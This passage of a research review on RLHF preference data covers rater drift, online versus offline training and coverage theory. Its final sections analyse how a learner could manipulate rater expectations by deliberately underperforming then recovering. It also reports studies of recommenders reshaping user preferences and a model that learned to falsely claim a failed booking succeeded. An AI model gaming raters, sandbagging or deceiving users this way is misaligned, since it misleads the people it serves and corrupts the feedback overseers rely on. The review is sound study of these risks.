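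Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters demanded better answers or just noticed more faults. They also couldn't see the prompts, so they can't rule out that people asked harder questions over time. Adjusting for the language, topic and difficulty of prompts and the length of conversations only reduced the rise from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, but those categories could miss some changes. The average quality of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so they can't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of anything else that also grew steadily.

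The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely changed as AI models improved. It was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, even though a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. The overall share is therefore a poor measure of progress, and average advantage has the same weakness.

Developers can correct for this kind of drift by including unchanged models in every round of ratings. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how much stricter voters had become, then subtracted that amount. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction is similar to giving each stage of training its own adjustment when fitting a reward model.

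### Other raters, mixed results

Feedback can also become more positive as the learner improves. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had people type instructions to an agent in a card-collecting game and retrained it on their feedback over eleven rounds. The agent's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Between the first and last rounds, the share of its actions that users praised rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, and the share they criticised fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. Average feedback wouldn't have risen if users had been reporting the advantage.

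Criticism and failures both fell by about half, so there is no clear sign that workers became stricter. But workers had to give feedback on at least 75% of instructions to stay in a better-paid group, which discouraged them from giving less feedback as the agent improved.

Suhr and Artzi also retested the first agent at the end, alongside the last one, without telling users which was which. The first agent's accuracy was now 70.4%, which they attribute to users adapting. Comparing the feedback it received in this test with its feedback from the first round could have helped show whether users had become stricter, but the published comparison covers only accuracy and game scores.

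*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students whose teams worked with an AI teammate in weekly sessions. Students rated the AI more helpful in sessions when it wrote more. After accounting for the AI's current behaviour, the researchers found no evidence that earlier impressions carried over to later sessions.

This suggests that students were judging what the teammate did that week, but the study is a weak test of whether their standards rose. The teammate changed little apart from one revision after the first session, so students had little improvement to get used to. The study also lasted only about five weeks. At the rate seen on Chatbot Arena, rejections would have risen by about two percentage points in that time, too little for a study of 48 people to detect.

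Scientists' ratings moved slightly in the other direction. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same human-written research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart, along with some AI-generated ideas. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no real change. The weight raters gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly, and the quality of the ideas they had just read did not affect their rating of the repeated one.

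After the first round, Zhang and colleagues used people's ratings to tune a system for selecting AI-generated ideas. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea gives a loss of 0.16. They conclude that the gain was temporary. But the correction relies on a single repeated idea per person, and the corrected estimate's confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45, so a real improvement is possible.

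Repeated ratings can differ even when nobody's standard has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. If each person's favourite stayed the same but they picked it only 80% of the time, they would also repeat their choice 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Some changes in labels may come from the rater's state during a labelling session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for this. A bad mood that lowers both answers' scores equally would cancel out in a comparison, but impatience with long answers would not.

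What people hear about a model can also affect their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes an experiment in which some users heard that a model was a cutting-edge flagship and others heard that the same model was older and weaker. People who thought it was the flagship still rated it higher after using it, though the gap had narrowed.

The reverse happened in the virtual-dog experiment, where people were kinder to a dog they believed was bad. A good reputation may raise ratings if people treat it as evidence of quality, but lower them if people use it as a standard to meet. Chatbot Arena shows voters the models' names only after they vote, so a model's reputation shouldn't directly affect its rating.

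### Relabelling old answers

Researchers could test this directly by changing the quality of AI that people are used to. They would have everyone label a saved set of answers, then randomly assign each person to use either a weaker or a stronger model on the same tasks for a week or two, without telling them which. Everyone would then label the saved answers again.

For each pair, raters would say which answer was better and whether each was acceptable. The set should also include pairs of opening replies from longer conversations. The table shows how labels from people who had used the stronger model should differ from labels from people who had used the weaker one.

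| What the experience changes | Is a saved answer acceptable? | Which finished answer is better? | Which opening reply is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| The rater's general standard | Less often | No difference | No difference |
| How well the rater expects a conversation to continue | No difference | No difference | More support for replies that depend on a good follow-up |
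| What the rater values in an answer | May differ | May differ | May differ |

The experiment wouldn't need to be very large if the effect matched the rise on Chatbot Arena. About 400 independent judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 15.5% and 23.3%. More would be needed if each person gave several, because one person's judgements tend to be alike.

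Nobody appears to have run this test on language-model outputs. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues called a very similar experiment the most direct test and listed it as future work. In *Rating the Pitch*, people rated the model they had just used, so it didn't test whether using a weaker or stronger model changes how people judge old answers.

In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) ran a new listening test on computer-generated voices from earlier competitions. The new ratings of each system correlated strongly with the original ones. But the correlation would be just as strong if every score had dropped by a full point, because it measures only whether the systems keep their relative positions. Even if scores had dropped, the test couldn't have shown whether hearing better voices was the cause, because it didn't use random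 assignment.

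## When is fresh preference data needed, and when will a stored set do?

A stored set of preference labels is enough if the model still gives the kinds of answers that people labelled, and people would still label them the same way. Training changes what a model writes, so the stored answers gradually become less relevant. In the main comparisons from 2024 and 2025, models trained on their own recent answers usually did better than models trained only on stored ones. But those studies used judges whose preferences never changed, so they can't show whether developers also need new labels because people's standards have changed.

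### Old outputs and old labels

Suppose an early model gives only the worst and middling of three possible answers, and a developer collects comparisons between those two. A later model gives only the middling and best answers. The stored labels are still correct, since everyone would still prefer the middling answer to the worst, but they don't help the later model choose between the answers it now gives, so the developer needs new labels that compare those.

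Now suppose the model hasn't changed, but people who used to accept the middling answer have started to reject it. The stored "acceptable" labels are out of date, and generating more answers won't help. The developer needs today's raters to relabel the old answers.

Collecting human labels on the model's current outputs deals with both problems at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Much of the research on "online" training uses a cheaper method, in which a reward model trained on the old labels scores the model's new answers. This concentrates training on what the model currently does, but adds no new human judgement.

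That leaves two kinds of error uncorrected. The reward model can rank the middling answer above the best one if it was fitted to pooled labels from different stages, and it will then repeat the mistake on every new batch. It can also misjudge answers unlike any in its training data, and training will then push the language model towards the answers the reward model overrates.

### How laboratories refreshed their data

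*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared two summarisers trained on human labels. One used labels collected as the model improved, while the other used only labels for the original model's outputs. Human labellers preferred the summariser trained on fresh labels 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a particular style, stored labels worked about as well, perhaps because style takes very little data to learn.

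By 2022, Anthropic was routinely collecting fresh preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the company used its best current model to collect new comparisons from crowdworkers. Researchers mixed these with the existing comparisons, trained a new reward model and a new assistant on the mixture, and repeated the cycle. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the typical interval as a week. RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so Anthropic collected data from several versions of the model at once.

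To test whether the new data helped, Anthropic trained two assistants with the same settings and amount of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection, mostly of answers by models that hadn't yet been through RLHF. The other used a mixture of three sets of about 15,000 comparisons each. The first set came from the original collection, the second compared answers that a reward model had selected from several attempts, and the third compared answers by models trained in later cycles. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

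The mixture contained both newer answers and newer labels, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Training a third assistant on the original answers with newly collected labels could have separated them. The new answers are the more likely cause, because a rise in raters' general standards mostly cancels out when they compare two answers.

In another Anthropic test, the researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained assistants to maximise one reward model's scores and checked the results with the other. The two sets of scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Here, changing standards can't explain the difference, because both halves came from the same pool of labels. The assistants had learned to exploit errors in one reward model. The test may understate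 the problem, because the two reward models could share some errors.

Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs annotators found almost equally good rose sharply over time. Meta attributes this to the improving models, because two good answers are hard to choose between. Stricter standards alone wouldn't make two answers seem more alike, so the rise is better evidence of changing outputs than of changing standards.

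Fresh labels on such pairs are also less informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers' rewards differ by only 0.5, a single rater picks the better one 62% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 40 raters to be right 95% of the time. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture alongside new labels throughout training.

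By 2025, laboratories were also training models on new outputs without asking people to label them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model first and then used it to score new outputs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that DeepSeek used an online method at scale to train its R1 reasoning model on problems with checkable answers and on other tasks.

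### Why new answers help even with old labels

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four public datasets of summaries and conversations. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, used in place of human raters, labelled the stored pairs and later evaluated the trained models.

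In the offline version, a language model with 770 million parameters learned directly from the stored pairs. In the online version, a separate preference model of the same size learned from those pairs, then labelled new answers as the language model produced them. Both versions used the same loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, although its lead was small on two of them. With either method, performance rose and then fell as the language model moved further from its starting point. The smaller preference model agreed less often with the golden one as the answers changed. The golden model's preferences were fixed, so unfamiliar answers must have caused that drop. New answers helped at first, but they didn't correct the errors of the model that scored them.

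Tang and colleagues then saved all the answers and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained on them as a stored set. Although only the order had changed, the shuffled set worked little better than the original stored set on most datasets. On the Chatbot Arena data, it came much closer to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model.

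Tang and colleagues also built a stored set entirely from the final online model's high-quality answers, but a model trained on it improved only slightly. Stored sets worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the model about to be trained. Comparisons seem most useful when they include answers the learner is likely to give at that point in training.

How much freshness matters also depends on the training method and model size. With a loss function that only trains the model to imitate the better answer in each pair, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. Larger language models benefited more from the shuffled data than smaller ones on two of the three tasks where Tang and colleagues tested this.

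Swamy and colleagues point out that generating more answers can't create new information about people's preferences, so it isn't obvious why online training should help when it uses the same human labels as offline training. They prove that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the best fit.

In practice, they found that the online model's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher on a summarising task, with GPT-4o as the judge. The online model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt and learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the human labels. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from training on more answers.

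Swamy and colleagues think the gap exists because recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the labels, and online training can then look for summaries that satisfy it, whereas offline training has to learn to write them directly from the labels. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model could pick out good summaries about as well as one of the same size.

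The paper also tested two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. Online training led by about one point at most when the summaries were only two words long, and it had no lead when the score depended on matching the words of a particular reference summary.

Both results fit the explanation, but neither proves it. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a stored set covers a larger share of them. On the matching task, the reward model may just have been too inaccurate to help.

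*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that a separate preference model plays a critical role in the gap. Its method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the stored pairs and uses the model's probabilities as labels. For example, a pair might be labeled with a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred, instead of just a winner. The aim is to get some of the benefit of online training without generating new answers.

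### What a stored set has to cover

A stored set can also fail because it leaves out answers that the model might start giving. Suppose a reference model gives the middling and best answers half the time each and never gives the worst one, so raters compare only the middling and best answers. With the settings from the earlier direct preference optimisation (DPO) example, the ideal policy gives the best answer 73% of the time and the middling one 27%.

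DPO learns from the ratio between those two probabilities, which is about 2.7 to 1. A policy that gives the worst answer 90% of the time can have the same ratio.

| Policy | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Fit to the stored labels | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 73% | 27% | 0% | Exact | 8.9 |
| Mostly bad | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | Exact | 0.9 |

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this problem in terms of *coverage*. A stored set has global coverage if there is some number C such that

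π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every prompt x, every answer y and every policy π that the learner might adopt. Here π_ref is the model that produced the stored answers. In words, no policy can favour an answer that had almost no chance of appearing in the stored data. The worst answer breaks this condition because its probability under π_ref is zero. *Local coverage* requires the same thing only of policies that stay close to the reference model.

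Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas online RLHF needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. For both methods, the possible performance loss is proportional to C√ε, where C is the coverage constant and ε is the average squared error of the learned scores on stored answers. If C is ten times larger, the same scoring error can cause ten times as much performance loss.

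The two methods differ because online RLHF uses new outputs to calculate the penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the worst answer one time in a million, and the trained model gives it 90% of the time. With the penalty weight of 4 used earlier, the penalty each time is 4 × ln(900,000), or about 55 points. DPO applies its penalty only to answers in the stored pairs, so the worst answer, which is not among them, receives no penalty.

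A developer can fix this without new labels. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, trains on stored comparisons but uses new, unlabelled outputs to calculate the penalty. On a summarising task, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4%, compared with 42.2% for DPO, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 50.5% and 44.4%. HyPO also kept both models closer to the reference model.

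HyPO still had a lower win rate than full online RLHF. Swamy and colleagues also found a gap between online and offline training when both used the same form of penalty. Poor coverage therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the advantage of new outputs.

Coverage can improve during training. If an early model gives the best answer 1% of the time, 100 pairs of its answers will contain the best one about twice. If one round of training raises that share to 10%, the next 100 pairs will contain it about 20 times and give much better evidence about it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this improvement can make repeated rounds of collection far more efficient than a single large one.

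In one theoretical analysis, a learner that collects preference labels in rounds needs a number proportional to ln(1/ε) to reach an error of ε. If all the labels are for the starting model's outputs, it needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. Ignoring other factors, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes twice as many labels when they are collected in rounds, and up to 100 times as many when they all come from the starting model.

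The theory assumes that each round brings new labels from a perfectly accurate judge with fixed preferences. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to training with an old reward model, or show what happens when standards change. Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough if developers carefully choose which answers to compare, following a sampling plan worked out before training.

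### When the best answers are already common

New outputs matter less if the reference model already gives good answers often. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by training models to produce answers of a particular length. They controlled how old the training answers were by changing how many the model generated before each round of updates.

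| What earned the most reward | Stored comparisons | Effect of fresher answers |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest possible answer | Similar to the reference model's answers | Faster learning and shorter answers |
| An answer of average length | Similar to the reference model's answers | Little difference |
| The shortest possible answer | Mostly much shorter than the reference model's answers | Faster learning, with a larger advantage |

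A stored set of preference data can be enough when people want something the model already does often, because the model doesn't have to move far from the stored answers. Fresh data is more useful when they want something it rarely does, since its new outputs show which parts of its behaviour have changed and which still need to.

Tajwar and colleagues found the same advantage for fresher answers when they used a model of human preferences instead of a length rule. But their "older" answers weren't very old. In the first length test, even the largest batches allowed only about four updates before the model generated new answers, so the results don't show how long a stored set stays useful. The definition of a good answer was also fixed in every test, so the results cover only the effect of fresher answers, not fresher judgments of them.

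### How often should a developer refresh the outputs?

Lanchantin and colleagues tested a wider range of schedules. They used DPO to train a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters on pairs of its own answers. In the offline version, all the answers came from the model as it was before training. In the other versions, an updated copy of the model generated new answers after a set number of training steps.

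The two tasks were maths problems, with answers checked by a program, and ordinary chatbot prompts, with answers scored by a fixed reward model. The chatbot results below are win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by a version of GPT-4 and adjusted for answer length.

| When the developer updated the model that generated answers | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Chatbot win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
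| Before any DPO training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

The maths result is the clearest evidence that new outputs can help on their own. A correct answer stays correct however good the model becomes, and the program that checks answers doesn't need to have seen similar ones before. So neither stale labels nor a reward model's errors can explain why updating the outputs added about five points.

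The chatbot gain was much larger but harder to interpret. The reward model favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues allowed for length when choosing which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval adjusts for it too, but the models may have exploited other errors. The reward model and final judge also had fixed preferences, so the experiment couldn't detect a change in what people want.

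On maths, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step, within the margin of error. Updating less often saves time, because a developer can generate many answers in parallel while training continues. On the chatbot task, updating every 100 steps was unstable with the settings tested, while updating every 5 or 10 steps worked well. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, which the model got through in 32 steps. A developer therefore has to find a suitable interval for each task.

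### When stored data do as well or better

Some results from 2026 favor stored data. *CroCo* (2026) trained a language model for Danish. With stored comparisons, DPO improved the model's average result by about 0.6 over the starting point after 200 steps, and the gain lasted. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point and gave more variable results, even though the same reward model scored the answers. The paper attributes this to the reward model being separate from the language model being trained. Because the gain from stored data was small, this is evidence that online training can fail to help, but not that stored data are much better.

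*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a weak model labels answers for a stronger one. Stored data consistently worked better. The researchers attribute this to the stored answers staying close to those the weak model had learned to judge. They warn that online training may do poorly unless developers keep updating the reward model as the outputs change.

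These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. New answers are more relevant to the model's current behaviour, but an old reward model may label them less accurately. Online training helps if the gain in relevance outweighs the loss in accuracy. No accuracy was lost on Lanchantin's maths problems, because a program could check any answer, but the loss can be large when the judge is weak or working in an unfamiliar language.

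Whether fresh data helps also depends on the training method. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares online and offline training for a model that generates images. With DPO, new images gave higher win rates on all five measures, by about 3 to 19 percentage points. But when the model learned to imitate the preferred images, the stored ones worked much better because they were of higher quality than the ones it generated during training.

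*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online preference training can only compare answers the model gives. If the model almost never gives the best answer, generating more of its usual answers won't reveal it, but a stored set that includes answers from experts or stronger models might.

Cost is another reason to use stored data. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes training an agent to carry out research tasks, where each attempt can involve a long series of actions. To avoid the expense of online training, the researchers generated several attempts at each task beforehand and paired the two best with the two worst, which gave them about 21,000 comparisons. The attempts came from the model they were about to train, so the stored set was at least up to date when training began.

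New outputs can still be worth collecting when they are easy to get. In *LIONs* (2024), researchers gave a model trained on 10,000 stored comparisons one round of online training with 10,000 new ones. It then did about as well on chatbot tests as a model trained on 100,000 stored comparisons, though the researchers note that this may depend on the reward model used.

### Checking what has changed

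A developer can check whether a model's outputs have changed, without any labels, by measuring how far the model has moved from the one that produced the stored answers. Tang and colleagues estimated this distance from one answer to each of 256 prompts. A large distance means the stored answers may no longer be relevant, but it doesn't show whether the reward model is wrong about the new answers.

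To find out whether a stored set will do, the developer needs today's raters to judge a set of stored pairs and a set of new ones without knowing which is which. If the reward model agrees with the raters on the stored pairs but not on the new ones, it has trouble with the new outputs. If the raters also disagree with the original labels on the stored pairs, the meaning of the labels may have changed.

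A developer should not expect perfect agreement from either comparison. In the small study of repeated ratings described earlier, people made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days. Disagreement with old labels is evidence of a change only if it exceeds this normal inconsistency. A developer would need about 560 independent judgements in each group to distinguish 60% agreement from 68%, far fewer than the million or more that Meta collected.

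A reward model's accuracy can also fall just because the new answers are closer in quality. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the original comparisons but 67% of comparisons of answers from later models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model's accuracy would drop this much if the typical difference in reward shrank from about 1.05 to 0.71. Asking several people to judge the same new pairs would show how much agreement is possible.

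Choices between two finished answers may stay usable for a long time, but thumbs-up labels, scores and comparisons of opening replies go stale more easily. For these three kinds, developers should record when people gave each label and which version of the model they were using.

| Have the outputs changed? | Has the meaning of the labels changed? | What to collect | How to tell | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
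| No | No | Nothing new for training | The model still gives similar answers, and today's raters agree with the old labels as often as people normally agree with themselves | A few hundred judgements to check |
| Yes | No | New outputs. The old reward model can score them if it is still accurate. Otherwise, people should label them. The old labels can stay in the mixture | The model's answers have moved away from the stored ones, but today's raters still agree with the old labels | Computing time to generate and score answers, plus raters' time if the reward model is inaccurate |
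| No | Yes | New human labels for the stored outputs, followed by a new reward model | The model still gives similar answers, but today's raters disagree with the old labels more than normal inconsistency would explain | Raters' time, but no new outputs |
| Yes | Yes | New outputs with new human labels, plus new labels for some stored outputs so that the old and new sets can be compared | The answers have moved, and today's raters also disagree with the old labels | The most expensive case: computing time, raters' time and a new reward model |

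## Could a learner gain by managing what its raters expect?

Fresh labels reflect raters' current standards, so a learner's behavior can affect the standard it faces later. If raters reward progress, a learner might get more praise by performing badly at first and then improving.

A learner could gain by deliberately getting worse and then recovering if raters criticize a drop in performance less than they praise an equal improvement. If they weigh the two equally, it gains nothing. The learner would also need an objective or a memory that spans many interactions, which ordinary training on separate episodes doesn't provide. The closest experiments show models manipulating users and underperforming on purpose, but none tests this strategy.

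### Dropping and recovering

Suppose a rater's feedback on each attempt is the change in performance since the last one:

fₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁,

where Pₜ is the learner's performance on attempt t, out of 10. When the feedback is added up over T attempts, all the levels in between cancel:

f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T = P_T − P₀.

A learner that falls from 8 to 4 and then returns to 8 gets feedback of −4 and +4, which adds up to zero, the same total as if it had stayed at 8. If later feedback counts for less, the learner loses points by dropping. With γ = 0.9, for example, the total is −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4.

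This cancellation is the idea behind *potential-based reward shaping*, a way of giving a learner extra guidance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a developer can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to a task's reward without changing which policies are best. The potential, Φ, can be any function of the state. Here it is the learner's performance level, so the state has to include that level. With the γ in this formula, the learner that drops and the learner that stays at 8 both total 8γ² − 8 over two attempts, so the drop makes no difference at any discount.

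Klassen (2016) goes through the proof of the theorem in a set of slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The extra reward lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. A rater's baseline cancels out of a policy-gradient update for a similar reason. Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward without this form can make a worse policy the best one, and that a developer can't rule this out without knowing more about the task.

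### Raters who forgive setbacks

Now suppose the rater gives losses half the weight of gains. The learner loses 2 points by falling from 8 to 4 and earns 4 by recovering, so it returns to 8 with a net gain of 2 points. In general, if losses have weight w, a drop of d points followed by a full recovery earns (1 − w)d. The learner can repeat this any number of times.

In the extreme case, w = 0, the rater praises progress and ignores setbacks. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

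Evidence on how people weigh setbacks is mixed. In more than half of their sessions in the rat-chasing study, volunteers mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones, which is close to w = 0. But Chen and colleagues cite customer satisfaction research which found that quality below expectations counts for more than quality above them. If losses count double, the same drop and recovery leaves the learner 4 points worse off. Neither study measured how people react when a learner gets worse and then recovers, so the right value of w for trainers is unknown.

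If the developer rewards the quality of each attempt as well as progress, the drop also reduces the reward for quality. Scoring 4 instead of 8 on one attempt loses 4 points of quality and gains 2 points of progress feedback, so the strategy increases total reward only if progress has more than twice the weight of quality.

### Starting low

Since the total is P_T − P₀, a learner can also gain by starting low. One that ends at 8 gets +6 if it started at 2, but nothing if it started at 8. This works only if the rater forms the low expectation from something unscored, such as a practice session or a modest description of the learner. If the rater already expects 8 and scores the first attempt, a performance of 2 gets −6, which cancels the later +6.

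Raters may also take several attempts to change their expectations. Suppose a rater expects level E, gives feedback P − E, and then moves E a fraction η of the way towards P. Each piece of feedback equals the change in E divided by η, so the total is

(final E − initial E) / η.

The table shows total feedback over twenty attempts. After each attempt, the fast rater updates its expectation fully (η = 1) and the slow rater updates a quarter of the way (η = 0.25). Both expect 8 at first, except in the last row.

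| What the learner does | Fast rater, equal blame | Fast rater, half blame | Slow rater, equal blame | Slow rater, half blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops to 4 once, then stays at 8 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Alternates between 4 and 8 | 0 | +20 | −6.8 | +6.5 |
| Stays at 8 with a rater who expects 2 | +6 | +6 | +23.9 | +23.9 |

With a slow rater, a low starting expectation is worth about four times as much, because the learner keeps exceeding it for many attempts. Repeated drops are worth less because the rater's expectation settles at around 6, which makes each return to 8 seem less impressive.

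A contrast effect like those in the Atari studies would help a learner that manages its raters' expectations, but Chatbot Arena voters didn't show one. The Arena data that Chen and colleagues analysed cover 129 models, so one model's poor answers would barely lower a standard based on all of them. A learner has more influence over the expectations of someone who works mainly with it.

The clearest evidence on low starting expectations comes from *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, in which 162 people rated a model before and after using it. Those who had read an understated description raised their ratings after using the model, and those who had read an overstated one lowered them. The change in ratings was strongly associated with whether the model had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two rating scales), but not clearly associated with the quality of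 the finished work (−0.01 and 0.11).

A learner would therefore benefit from low expectations if it were rewarded for the change in its ratings, but not if it were rewarded for the final rating, because the undersold models never fully caught up with the oversold ones. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because people's expectations came from a web page rather than from the model's own behaviour.

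### What the strategy requires

A deliberate drop in performance lowers the learner's reward in one interaction and raises it in a later one. With the forgiving fast rater, the poor answer gets −2 and the next answer gets +4. If the developer treats each answer as a separate episode, training makes the poor answer less likely, because the later +4 is not credited to it.

Standard RLHF gives the learner even less opportunity to gain by lowering expectations. The reward model scores each answer independently of earlier ones, so the learner can't raise later scores by first doing badly. Human raters may remember the model from one round of data collection to the next, but the training algorithm doesn't credit mistakes in one round for higher ratings in a later one.

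The learner also needs some information about the rater, such as whether the same person will see its next attempt and how quickly that person's expectations change. Trial and error could find a pattern that is reliably rewarded, so the learner doesn't need an explicit theory of the rater. But the pattern has to be regular enough to find, and it disappears if a different stranger rates each answer.

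Short episodes can create the opposite incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that recommends clickbait. Clickbait is the best choice if the system maximizes only the next click, but it is a mistake over a longer horizon, because users become disillusioned and click less. Similarly, a chatbot trained on immediate reactions has an incentive to oversell its work, even if that makes its next answer disappointing.

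### Selection and memory

Developers could still create the long-term incentive unintentionally. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a simple test with the same structure as a deliberate drop. At every step, an agent could give up half a point immediately to gain a full point on the next step. The researchers trained the agents on immediate reward alone (γ = 0), so the agents should have learned not to make the sacrifice.

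Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method behaved as intended. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. Many agents made the sacrifice under this setup, especially in large populations. Each agent's own training ignored the future, but agents that made sacrifices tended to score better and so were copied more often.

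A separate experiment shows that setting γ = 0 doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore delayed rewards, even without selection. In three of five Q-learning runs, the agent kept making the sacrifice 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually makes the sacrifice has usually just made it, so the delayed point from the last sacrifice tends to arrive as the agent gives up the next half-point. The algorithm can then wrongly credit that point to the current sacrifice.

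AI developers also choose between versions of a model. If a developer tested ten versions with users for a month and kept the one whose ratings rose most, the choice would favour versions that started badly, even if none did so deliberately. Choosing by average rating would be safer, although with forgiving raters it could still favour a version whose performance went up and down.

Agents with long-lived memory could acquire the incentive more directly. Recent training methods already extend across episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, which trains an agent on rewards from a series of episodes, so that exploring in an early one can increase reward in later ones. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes agents that keep the full record of earlier episodes in their context. *MAGE* (2026)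 trains an agent on the reward from the final episode and has it carry its written reflections forward from earlier ones.

Rewarding only the final episode would be risky with a rater whose expectations move, because poor early episodes would not reduce the learner's reward. Suppose the slow rater starts out expecting 8. A learner that performs at 4 nine times and then at 8 gets +3.7 for the last attempt, because by then the rater expects less, while a learner that performs at 8 throughout gets zero. This happens even if the rater praises and blames equally. These three methods are for learning a fixed task or playing against an unchanging opponent, so they show that the necessary time span is available, but not that agents use it to manage raters.

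### Evidence that learners influence their raters

Carroll and colleagues provide the most general theory, in which a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state" that an AI system can change. This state includes beliefs, so it could include what a rater expects of a learner.

In one of their examples, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy content, so the first recommendation scores −100. But it also changes his preferences, so each later recommendation scores +100. If the system maximises the total of Bob's reactions, each scored by his preferences at the time, it gains by converting him when there are three or more steps. An objective can therefore reward a system for making a person easier to satisfy, even if the person would have objected beforehand.

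They also prove that a long enough horizon always creates such an incentive if the average reward after the influence is higher than the best available without it. The proof assumes the change is permanent. A rater's expectations would rise again as the learner recovered, so the proof doesn't show that a learner would gain by letting its performance drop and then recovering.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that language models can learn to influence feedback in practice. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

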